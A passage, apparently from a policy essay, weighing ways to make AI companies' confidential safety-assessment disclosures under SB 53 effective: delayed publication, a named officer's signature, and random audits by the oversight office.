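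Delayed publication would bring back outside readers and make lawsuits easier to start. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some sensitive details to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. Secrets about AI models go out of date quickly, so a two-year-old account of a company's monitoring should be much less useful to an attacker than a current one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, which is a sensible reason for a delay of weeks or months. The best evidence that future publication can change present conduct is mixed. It comes from European companies whose tax rates rose before their first public tax reports were due. A long delay would also let the responsible executives leave before publication, as most of DuPont's board did.

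Requiring a named officer to sign the disclosure would be meant to preserve its effect inside the firm. Some executives who signed their companies' toxic-release reports ordered cuts in those releases, but they also expected publicity, so this is weak evidence that a signature alone works. A signature on a confidential summary would probably be effective only if the signer faced personal penalties. It would at least prevent a chief executive from claiming later that nobody had mentioned the problem.

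Random audits would do the most to make up for the lack of readers, because they raise the chance that somebody checks. The office could pick one in ten summaries at random, ask for the full assessment and interview the people who wrote it, instead of skimming every summary. A company that files every three months would then have about a 57% chance of being audited at least once within two years. The inspections of Italian banks and the experiment with independent pollution auditors in Gujarat both suggest that checking improves what firms report. There is less evidence that it improves what they do, and a penalty of only $1 million would limit the effect. The office would also need staff who can recognise a poor assessment and a legal right to see the full assessment, neither of which SB 53 provides.
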